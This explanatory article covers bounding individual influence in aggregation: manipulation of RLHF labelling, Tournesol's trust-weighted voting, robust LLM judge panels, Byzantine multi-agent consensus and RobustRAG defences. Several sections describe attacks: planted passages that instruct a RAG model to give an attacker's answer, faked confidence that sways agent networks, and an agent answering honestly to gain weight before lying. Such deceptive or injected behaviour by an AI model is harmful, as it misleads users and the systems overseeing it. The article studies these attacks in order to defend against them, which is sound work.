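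There is a good case for giving minority groups more weight. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective systematically disadvantages minorities, and recommends learning separate rewards for people with different preferences. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains the model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, but it needs enough data from that group to learn what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that a minority had to make up about 20% of the labellers before MaxMin-RLHF brought that group close to parity with the majority.

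Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set a minimum level of welfare for each person. Their method maximises total welfare as usual, but gives more weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In their test on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, some people were worse off under pooled RLHF than if the model had chosen at random. Welfare minimums prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

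The main objection to giving extra weight to people in greater need is that it rewards them for overstating their need. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the lie that works against averaging also works against MaxMin-RLHF. In the earlier example with two labellers, if the second has weights of (½, ½), the first can again get the technical answer by pretending to dislike warmth.

Welfare minimums have a similar weakness. Suppose you want both detail and warmth, with weights of (1, 1), while everyone else wants warmth and less detail. The model chooses full warmth and the lowest level of detail, so your reward is 1 − 1 = 0. A minimum of zero gives you no extra protection. But if you hide your interest in warmth and report (1, 0), your apparent reward is −1. To bring it up to zero, the model has to raise detail to neutral, and your true reward becomes 1.

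A developer can avoid this by basing the weights on something other than the reported preferences. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) either selects a demographically representative panel or reweights all the labellers to match one, so making more comparisons does not give a labeller more weight. Random dictatorship remains strategyproof under any weights set before people report. A developer could give low-income students a combined weight of 40% without giving them a reason to exaggerate, although other students might then claim to be poor. Whoever sets the weights also gains considerable power, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge.

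### Covering all of one person's labels with differential privacy

Strategyproofness does not deter someone who wants to damage the model. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) limits each labeller's influence, whatever their motive, by applying differential privacy to all of one person's labels together.

The simplest way to limit each labeller's influence is to flip some labels at random, but this works badly for people who contribute many labels. To protect one person's 67 labels with a combined ε of 2, the developer would have to flip so many that each recorded label matched the true one only 50.7% of the time. For a fixed number of people, the method's error bound grows as each person supplies more labels.

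Zhang and colleagues instead average the gradients from each person's labels, remove outliers and add noise to the result. Their error bound falls as people contribute more labels, and the method outperformed other per-person privacy methods in tests on summarising text and controlling its sentiment. However, the method still adds noise to honest labels, and its guarantee weakens when several people act together, as VaultGemma's guarantee did across several training sequences.

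### Labellers acting together

The guarantee for Pessimistic Median of MLEs covers one labeller at a time. It holds whatever the others report, so honest reporting is close to each labeller's best strategy even if everyone else lies. It does not cover labellers who coordinate their lies.

In the table of five labellers, honest reports lead to full detail and the lowest level of warmth. Labeller B badly wants warmth, and labeller E badly wants less detail. They can agree that B will report a weight of −1 for detail and E a weight of 1 for warmth. Both medians then change sign, so the model becomes warm and much less detailed, which neither could have achieved alone. B's reward rises from −2 to 2 and E's from −1 to 1, while A's falls from 3 to −3.

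Such a trade requires at least two features. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, note that a median of single numbers resists manipulation by groups as well as individuals. They study the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported weights. A coalition of fewer than half the voters cannot move it arbitrarily far. However, a single voter can sometimes gain by lying, and no fixed factor limits that gain in every case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that voters may learn to exaggerate their views on the most divisive features, which encourages others to do the same.

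Random dictatorship caps a coalition's influence at its members' combined chance of being picked, but the members may still gain by coordinating. In the example with ten different favourites, everyone would benefit from agreeing to report the compromise as their first choice.

The median lets any three of the five labellers control both features, and one person with three accounts could do the same. Developers who hire labellers can check their identities, but checking is harder when feedback comes from the public. The Tournesol rating platform, for example, has to decide how much voting power to give accounts it cannot verify.

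## Limiting each voter on the Tournesol rating platform

Tournesol is a public website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and an algorithm turns their comparisons into recommendations. Anyone can open an account, so the platform limits how far each voter can move a video's score. The paper *Tournesol* (Beylerian, Colbois and colleagues, 2022) explains how the system works, and a 2024 revision, retitled *Solidago*, gives newer settings and figures.

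In September 2024 the platform had more than 10,000 users and over 190,000 comparisons, covering more than 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had been compared about 11 times. A browser extension shows Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page. The Firefox version had 1,707 users in May 2026, and Tournesol was still updating it.

The platform uses a weighted version of the limit that Allouah and colleagues place on the effect of removing one voter. They call this property *Lipschitz resilience*. Each voter n has a weight, wₙ, and a voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if, for any two sets of weights w and w′,

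|score(w) − score(w′)| ≤ L × Σ |wₙ − w′ₙ|

A voter with weight w can therefore move any score by at most L × w by joining the vote. This holds even if nobody else has rated the video, which can easily happen with so many videos.

### Trust from email addresses and vouching

Tournesol first gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. Its managers keep a list of email domains that they consider hard to use for creating fake accounts, such as those of the Swiss university EPFL and the World Health Organization. An account with a confirmed address at one of these domains starts with a score of 0.8, while an account with a Gmail address starts at 0.

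Users can also vouch that someone else is a real person with only one active account. The program passes trust along these vouches until the scores settle. For user m, the result is

trustₘ = min(1, startₘ + 0.8 × Σ vₙₘ × trustₙ)

where the sum covers everyone who vouched for m. In the 2022 settings, vₙₘ is 1 divided by 10 plus the number of people n has vouched for. The extra 10 means that vouching for a second person hardly reduces what the first receives.

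If a user with a trust of 0.8 vouches for one person, that person gains 0.8 × 0.8/(10 + 1), or about 0.06. Someone with a Gmail address would need 14 such vouches to reach the trust that an EPFL address gives immediately. The tests in *Solidago* use 5 instead of 10, which reduces the number of vouches needed to 8.

An attacker with one trusted account could vouch for thousands of false accounts, which could then vouch for one another. But an account passes on at most 80% of its trust, and the accounts that receive it pass on at most 80% of that. The total gain across all accounts is therefore at most

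trust × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 4 × trust

An account with a trust of 0.8 can add at most 3.2 in total, however many false accounts it creates. This limit applies to each trusted account, so it holds for each person only if the listed organisations don't give anyone several addresses.

### From trust to voting weight

Users with no trust still get some weight on every video they rate. If T is the total trust of everyone who has rated a video, the program can distribute extra weight of up to

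2 + 0.1 × T

It uses this allowance to raise everyone with low trust to the same minimum weight, which can be at most 1. Anyone whose trust is above the minimum keeps that trust as their weight.

Suppose three people with a trust of 0.8 rate a video. Their total trust T is 2.4, so the allowance is 2.24. Raising all three to a weight of 1 uses 0.6 of it. If ten unverified accounts then rate the video, the allowance can raise each of them only to 0.224, and the three trusted voters go back to 0.8. The unverified accounts have a combined weight of 2.24, almost as much as the trusted voters' 2.4. A thousand unverified accounts would also have a combined weight of 2.24.

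Users can keep their ratings private, but private ratings count for half. Beylerian and colleagues recognise that people may need privacy to promote a video that criticises their government or employer. But outsiders cannot audit private ratings, so attackers are likely to prefer them. The rule also halves the influence of honest people who have good reason to fear retaliation.

### Scoring one person's comparisons

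To compare two videos, a contributor moves a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one the platform should recommend more. The program then scores every video that person has compared. It uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for how far the person moved the slider, as well as which video they preferred.

The model also pulls every score towards zero, so a video needs several comparisons to get an extreme score from one person. When the developers tried a pull ten times stronger, only videos with a large number of comparisons could reach very high or low scores. They worried that with a pull ten times weaker, a single comparison might be enough to produce an extreme score.

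This step needs no cap because it affects only the voter's own scores. For security, voters also influence only the videos they have compared. A model could predict how they would rate other videos. This would help with videos that few people have seen, but it would also let an attacker influence more videos. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) studies how to make such predictions while ensuring that preferring a video never lowers its score.

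### Putting people on the same scale

People use scores differently, and they choose which videos to rate. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two voters who agree completely but seem not to:

| | Video A | Video B | Video C | Video D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | −3 | −2 | 0 | not rated |
| Second voter | not rated | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Second voter, rescaled | not rated | −2 | 0 | 1 |

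Both voters rated videos B and C, with a gap of 2 between the first voter's scores and 4 between the second's. Halving the second voter's scores makes the gaps equal, and then subtracting 2 from each makes the two voters' scores for B and C match. Both voters' scores are now on the same scale, so they can be used together to rank all four videos.

With more voters, each such comparison counts as a vote on how to adjust someone's scale. A malicious voter could use these votes to distort other people's scores, so the method, called Mehestan, limits each voter's influence here too. It applies a limit of L/7 at each step, which keeps a voter's total effect on any final score below L.

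Tournesol uses a modified version. The program selects up to 100 of the most active contributors with a trust of at least 0.1, puts them on a common scale and then fits everyone else to it. In 2022 the developers chose to favour accuracy over security at this stage. The tests in *Solidago* use a limit of 1 for rescaling, ten times looser than the limit of 0.1 for the final score.

Beylerian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that they have no security proof for the whole pipeline. The cap of L × w limits a voter's direct effect on a score, but a selected contributor may also have an indirect effect by changing other people's scales.

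### The quadratically regularised median

To combine the rescaled scores for a video, Allouah and colleagues use the *quadratically regularised median*. This is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ wₙ × |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score. Without the first term, z would be an ordinary weighted median. The first term pulls it towards zero, the default score for a video with no ratings.

Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of wₙ, however far away that score is. The first term pulls it back with a force of z/L. Unless z coincides with someone's score, these forces balance when

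z = L × (weight of voters above z − weight of voters below z)

A new voter with weight w adds a force of at most w. Moving z by L × w changes the opposing force by w, so the voter can't move z any further than that.

Suppose L is 0.1, as on Tournesol, and everyone has a weight of 1. Three honest voters give a video 0.5, and hostile voters then give it −10.

| Hostile voters | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
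|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −7.6 | −10 | −0.7 |

Each hostile voter lowers the regularised median by exactly 0.1. The ordinary median resists one hostile voter better but gives ten of them complete control over the result. If nobody else had rated the video, a single hostile voter would move the ordinary median to −10 but the regularised one only to −0.1.

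Tournesol converts z to a displayed score between −100 and 100, using 100 × z/√(1 + z²), and recommends only videos that score at least 20. The three honest voters give the video a score of 28.7. One hostile voter with full weight lowers the score to 19.6, so Tournesol stops recommending the video. If the ten hostile accounts were unverified, their combined weight would be 2.24, as calculated earlier, and they would lower the score to 1.6. The cap prevents them from driving the score far below zero, but they can still stop the video from being recommended.

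Promoting a video is harder, because two voters with full weight can raise an unrated video to at most 19.6, and a recommendation therefore needs at least three. Unverified accounts have a combined weight of at most 2 on a video that no trusted user has rated, so they cannot get it recommended by themselves, however many there are.

An attacker with one trusted account might be able to produce a score of about 54. The account has a trust of 0.8 and can pass 3.2 to false accounts, for a total of 4. That raises the allowance for extra weight to 2.4, so the total weight would be 6.4.

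These examples use the median, but Tournesol uses a version that targets the 20th percentile. With plenty of voters, a video gets a high score only if voters with about 80% of the voting weight rate it that highly. A voter who rates the video below its current score pulls the score down four times as hard as a voter who rates it above pulls it up. This makes a video harder to promote than the figures above suggest, but easier to bury. A single hostile voter would outweigh the three honest ones and push the score below zero.

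### Rarely rated videos and unverified voters

L determines how many people must agree before a video can get a high score. The table gives the highest possible score under the median if every voter has a weight of 1.

| Voters in favour | L = 0.05 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 37.1 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 28.7 | 51.4 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 44.7 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 44.7 | 70.7 | 89.4 |

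The developers compared these three values on Tournesol's own data and chose 0.1. They feared that with L at 0.05, only videos with a very large number of voters would get a noteworthy score, while at 0.2, three people could already push a video's score above 40.

Someone who discovers an excellent video that nobody else has rated can therefore raise it only to 10. An active user who posted in *Tournesol (English)*, an online discussion group, had compared about 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared. Tournesol could not recommend any of those until other people rated them. The platform also sets its zero point so that most rated videos score above it, which leaves unrated ones near the bottom.

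The same limit applies to experts. If a doctor notices a dangerous mistake in a popular health video, the doctor's rating counts no more than that of any other voter with the same weight. Beylerian and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Tournesol could verify expertise and give experts more influence on relevant topics, but left this to future work.

Honest users without a listed email address or vouches lose the most influence on popular videos. Suppose 50 people with a trust of 0.8 and 200 unverified people rate the same video. The allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6, so each unverified person has a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.8 for a trusted user. The 200 unverified people have less combined weight than eight trusted users, even if they know something the trusted group doesn't.

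A tighter cap also makes it harder to recover preferences that everyone shares. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan succeeds when voters agree, each pair of voters has rated at least two of the same items differently, and the number of voters per item exceeds

(8/L) × (largest gap between scores / smallest gap)²

In the four-video example, the true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. If L is 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 1,280 voters for every video. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Tournesol's videos average only about 11 comparisons each. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) explores combining comparisons with direct ratings, which could help platforms learn more from limited participation.

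In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, Allouah and colleagues found that setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when no voters were malicious, but made the results much more reliable when some were. With very few ratings, stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking the median was more accurate than Mehestan, which could not find enough voters with items in common. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, so the simulations do not show how well the method would resist a group that chose its targets carefully.

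## Limiting each agent's vote in panels and networks of AI agents

Tournesol asks volunteers to rate videos, but developers often use AI models, called judges, to rate the work of other AI models. A panel's score is usually the average of its judges' scores. Averaging smooths out small disagreements, but it also gives each judge unlimited influence over the result, like the eleventh rater's influence over a plain mean.

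### Panels that score answers independently

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses panels in which the judges never see one another's scores. Each judge rates an answer on up to five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a program reads the numbers from its reply. If the reply is garbled or the judge refuses, the program records a zero for every attribute. Across 13 judges, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one set of test questions and 3.4% on another. The highest rate for any single judge was 33%. Judges can also fail in other ways, such as giving almost everything top marks.

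The analysis uses the contamination model from Huber's 1964 work. Judge i usually gives scores scattered around the true score y, but with probability αᵢ it gives a corrupted score, which may come from any distribution. If the corrupted scores have a mean of μᵢ, the average of N judges has an expected error of

bias = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ × (μᵢ − y)

Suppose the true score is 3 and one judge in a panel of three fails 10% of the time. If its failures produce zeros, the bias is −0.1. If they produce 1,000, perhaps because the program reads the wrong number from the reply, the bias is about 33. Adding judges does not bound the bias, because a single corrupted judge can outweigh any number of others with a large enough score.

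However, the proof depends on scores outside the scale. If the program clipped every score to a scale of 0 to 4, the bias in this example could not exceed 0.1 in either direction.

RoPoLL keeps the judges and replaces the average with the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the judges' sets of scores. As with the votes on Tournesol, a judge's pull does not grow with distance, so one that reports 1,000 pulls no harder than one that reports 4. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several attributes, suppose a share α of the judges are corrupt and the others are all within a distance r of the true scores. The result is then within

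r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the true scores. For one corrupt judge in three, that is about 1.15r. The factor is 1.7 when 45% are corrupt and grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three by replacing a random share of the scores with corrupted ones. The average and the geometric median differed most when the corrupted scores were far outside the scale. With 40% of scores corrupted on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers that people had rated from 0 to 4, the typical error was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. Neither result would be usable, since even the smaller error is more than twice the width of the scale. The geometric median can't withstand corruption in two or more of the three scores, which happens 35% of the time at that rate. Clipping scores to the scale would have kept both errors to 4 or less.

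A more informative test randomly set each attribute of a corrupted score to the top or bottom of the scale, so clipping would not change these scores. With 30% of scores corrupted, the typical error on HelpSteer 2 was 1.18 for the geometric median and about 1.45 for the average of the same judges. When the corrupted scores were all zeros, or a mirror image of the true ones, the two methods' errors differed by at most about 0.3. The panel using the geometric median had 38 billion parameters in total, and its error of 1.18 was lower than the 1.55 of a single judge with 675 billion. But 30% of the single judge's scores were also corrupted, and there were no other judges' scores to offset them.

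The protection was cheap. Without any corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%.

### When agents read one another's answers

A judge in such a panel affects the result only through its own scores. In many systems, though, agents exchange answers and revise them before voting, so an agent can also affect the result by persuading others. Suppose seven agents have one vote each and six of them favour the right answer. If the seventh writes an argument that persuades three of the others to switch to its answer, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. One agent has then decided the result, even though it cast only one vote.

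Computer scientists have long studied how participants can agree when some of them are unreliable. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem. A *Byzantine agent* may behave in any way at all, which includes telling different things to different agents. If messages carry no signatures, n participants can be sure of reaching agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if

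n ≥ 3f + 1

Tolerating one Byzantine agent therefore takes four participants, and tolerating two takes seven.

The case of three participants shows why. A sends an instruction to B and C, who then compare what they received. If B received "yes" but C reports "no", either A sent conflicting instructions or C is lying, and B cannot tell which. If B and C always believe A, a dishonest A can leave them with different instructions. If B sometimes believes C instead, a dishonest C can make B disobey an honest A. Digital signatures remove this limit, because C cannot forge an instruction from A.

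The protocol guarantees that all honest participants finish with the same answer, and that if they all started with the same answer, they keep it. That answer may still be wrong. If five of seven agents are honest but start with the same mistaken belief, they will settle on it even when the protocol works perfectly.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested the bound with 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, and a growing number of Byzantine ones. The agents tried to agree on a number, and each saw only the proposals from the previous round. Under the bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate at most seven Byzantine ones. With a filter that discarded extreme proposals, the agents reached agreement almost every time, even with more than seven Byzantine agents. This result is consistent with the bound, which covers the worst possible attack. The Byzantine agents in this experiment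 did not know about the filter and pushed for extreme values, which it is designed to remove.

### Confidence-weighted voting with six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct decisions even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. Its method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to confident agents. It measures confidence either by asking each agent for a number between 0 and 1 or by using a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

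An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

With the probe, the share of agents giving the right answer rose from 14% to 100% when every agent was connected to every other. It reached only 43% when the agents formed a chain, though the system's final choice was still right every time. Self-reported confidence was less reliable. With it, the final choice on a test of safety judgements was right only 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the network.

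The classical bound allows only two Byzantine agents among seven, but these experiments posed an easier problem because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol. In the tests with self-reported confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. On maths questions in the fully connected network, 70% of all initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, and chose them so that the strong model would tend to succeed where the weak one failed.

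The method therefore depends on faulty agents being recognisable. If six of seven agents are faulty but their answers and confidence scores look just like an honest agent's, no rule can pick out the honest one. The confidence rule also does the opposite of capping an agent's influence. If six agents support one answer with a confidence of 0.9 and the seventh claims 1.0 for another, all the seventh agent's neighbours switch to its answer, whatever its argument. The probe is harder to fool, but it needs access to every model's internals, and an attacker who runs their own agent controls what data the probe receives from it.

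### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the effect of false confidence and proposed a method in which every agent evaluates the others' answers for itself. Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and uses its own model to score each answer it receives. It ignores any confidence that the sender claims.
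3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest F, or all of them if there are fewer. F is the number of bad neighbours the system is meant to tolerate.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then writes a new answer or keeps its old one, and scores the result.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose F is 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It discards the three lowest-scoring answers and reads the other three neighbours' answers. With seven agents and six rounds, the process takes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 language model calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

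Discarding messages could split the network into isolated groups. To prevent this, the network must be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A fully connected network of seven meets this condition for F = 3, because the smaller group has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside it. It is also required that no agent has more than F bad neighbours.

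Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. Both guarantees can hold even when an agent accepts persuasive falsehoods. For example, with three attackers in the network of seven, each honest agent has three honest neighbours and three hostile ones. If the hostile answers score higher, the agent may keep them all and discard every answer from its honest neighbours.

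SAC does not guarantee that honest agents will finish with the same answer, so it can aim to tolerate three bad agents among seven. Classical agreement would need ten participants to tolerate the same number.

Most of the experiments used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, which repeated answers from a weak model and reported a confidence of 1.0. The HMMT-25 test used four strong agents and three attackers. The table gives the strong agents' accuracy, in percent, before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

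| Test | Strong model | Confidence-weighted method | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25 (competition maths) | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

SAC limited the damage from a lie that ruined the confidence-weighted method. But in four of the five tests, the strong agents ended up slightly less accurate than if they had ignored everyone else. On HMMT-25, they started out right on every problem, so a plain majority vote among all seven agents, with no discussion, would have been right every time too. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93% of the problems. The weaker agents often gained more accuracy than the strong agents lost, such as on MATH-500,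 where the weaker agents rose from 42% to 55%.

These attackers did not write arguments designed to earn high scores, so the experiments barely test persuasion. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer.

### Independent scoring in place of a leader

Another way to limit persuasion is to stop agents from reading one another's answers while they write their own. DecentLLMs, described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), does this by dividing the agents into workers and evaluators. It is an alternative to systems in which a leader proposes one answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. In those systems, a malicious leader can waste a whole round, and the voters may accept a mediocre answer when better ones exist.

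In DecentLLMs, the workers answer the question separately. Each evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores and compute the geometric median for each answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. The system assumes signed messages, a known maximum delay and an honest majority in both groups, so it does not need 3f + 1 participants.

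On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% for leader-based systems that require two-thirds of the votes and 50% for those that require a simple majority. But Jo and Park estimated the last two figures by assuming that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, and real leaders would sometimes propose better ones. DecentLLMs has a clearer advantage in speed. It took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were malicious, while the simulated delay for leader-based systems grew with each malicious leader.

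Another test added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave 100 points to a deliberately spoiled answer and zero to every other answer. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven.

A plain average would have done almost as well as the geometric median, which protected against only one more dishonest evaluator because no evaluator could award more than 100 points. The honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the spoiled one 181. Five dishonest evaluators would have raised the spoiled answer to 681 points, and a sixth to 781.

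Workers can still influence evaluators, since every evaluator reads every answer. The spoiled answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, which are easy to spot, but a subtler error might mislead many evaluators at once. Even in this example, the honest evaluators' scores were unreliable enough that a wrong answer ranked above two correct ones.

### When models fail together

Models that share a weakness can act like a coalition even though nobody has coordinated them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel provides about as much information as

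k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which means that no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority was right on 72% of the questions, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge did almost as well as the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%.

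Choosing models from different developers may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from questions whose outcomes were in the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models also tend to agree more when they are both wrong, so a panel of more accurate judges may be less diverse.

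Shared errors weaken RoPoLL's protection, since two failures in a panel of three are enough to defeat it. If each judge fails 10% of the time independently, at least two fail together on 2.8% of answers. In a simple model where the failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 6.4%. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 in whether judges came close to the true scores. However, their corruption tests changed each judge's scores independently, so they do not show how well RoPoLL works when judges fail together.

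The problem is most obvious when the voters are copies of one model. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2026) added stray punctuation and typing errors to maths questions, then took a vote among up to 25 answers from the same model. Larger groups were more accurate, and most of the improvement came between one agent and five. But groups of every size were less accurate on the altered questions than on the clean ones. Capping each agent's vote does not limit the influence of the person who writes the question, because every agent reads it.

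*From Many Voices to One* introduces CARE, a method that tries to correct for errors the judges share. It treats their scores as a mixture of the answer's true quality and other influences that affect several judges, such as the answer's length. If three judges all prefer long answers, their agreement on a long answer then counts for less. According to Kohli, CARE reduces errors by up to 25%. In Kohli's own tests, two older methods that weight judges by their accuracy or their pattern of mistakes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, so no choice of weights could have corrected those.

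### When one agent in five is right

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. Four are right 60% of the time, and the fifth is right 90% of the time. If only the fifth agent is right on a question, equal voting produces the wrong answer by four votes to one.

The developer could instead give more weight to better agents. By a standard result, the most accurate weights for independent voters are proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the agent is right. Each of the four agents gets a weight of 0.41, and the fifth gets 2.20, about 5.4 times as much. The fifth agent now outvotes the other four combined, so the right answer wins, but the fifth agent also decides every other question.

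| Fifth agent's weight (others have 1) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if an attacker controls the fifth agent | Winner when only the fifth is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 47.5% | Wrong answer |
| 3 | 89.0% | 13.0% | Wrong answer |
| 5.4 | 90.0% | 0% | Right answer |

Giving the fifth agent a weight of 3 captures most of the gain in overall accuracy, and the other four can still overrule it when they all agree, so this weight does not help when only the fifth agent is right. To overturn four agents who agree, the fifth needs more weight than all of them combined, and then their votes never matter.

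Because the weights also depend on past performance, an attacker's agent could answer honestly until it had enough weight to control the result, then start to lie.

The fifth agent could win without extra weight if the others recognised that its answer was better, for example by checking a calculation. SAC gives agents the chance to do this, but they often don't. In the MATH test, the strong agents were right about 80% of the time, yet after six rounds of reading their answers, the weaker agents' accuracy had risen only from 26% to 34%.

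## Limiting each retrieved passage with RobustRAG

AI systems often answer questions using documents that strangers wrote. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds the passages most relevant to a question, such as the top ten web results, and a language model uses them to write an answer. This gives the model newer or more specialised information than its training data contains. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search feature work this way.

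Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, with no limit on how much any one of them can change the answer. For example, one passage out of ten might contain a false claim or an instruction to give a particular answer, and the model reads it together with the nine uncorrupted ones. Researchers call this attack *retrieval corruption*.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of corrupting one of ten retrieved passages. When that passage contained an instruction, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions about recent news, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 1%. When the passage contained false text without an instruction, the model gave the attacker's answer to 76% of the questions.

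Later models have the same weakness. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) edited the evidence that a Llama 3.1 model retrieved to check facts. The model was fooled 0.4% of the time when the evidence was clean, 35.7% with one corrupted passage, and 72.0% with three. *RAGStress* (2026) compared five models that were almost always right with clean passages and found that they differed widely once the passages were corrupt. Moderate contradictions sometimes did more damage than obvious ones.

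### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, uses a strategy called *isolate-then-aggregate*. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. One bad passage can then corrupt only one answer in ten, much as one training example could change only one vote in the tool-calling agent.

For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. For free text, where different wordings would split the vote, RobustRAG has two methods. The first counts keywords:

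1. The model answers from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer does not raise its count.
3. It discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
4. The model answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing the passages.

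For short answers, the threshold is

min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.

The other method chooses one token at a time, like Ghitu and Wicker's vote. The model reads each passage separately and gives each possible next token a probability. The method adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and chooses the token with the highest total. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For long answers, the method chooses the top token only if its total exceeds the second-highest by more than a set margin, η. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would have chosen with no passages.

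### A certificate for ten passages with one corrupted

Suppose an attacker inserts one passage into the top ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked one and leaving nine clean passages. A user asks for the name of the highest mountain. The model gives an answer from seven of the clean passages and "I don't know" from the other two.

| Keyword | Clean answers containing it | Does it reach the final prompt? |
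|---|---|---|
| Everest | 6 | Always |
| Nepal | 2 | Always |
| Himalayas | 1 | Only if the attacker adds it |
| Fuji | 0 | Never |

If the malicious passage also produces an answer, n is 8 and the threshold is 1.6. The attacker can add 1 to any keyword's count but cannot lower a count, so "Himalayas" can reach 2 and pass the threshold, while "Fuji" can reach only 1. If the malicious passage produces "I don't know", the threshold is 1.4 and only "Everest" and "Nepal" are kept.

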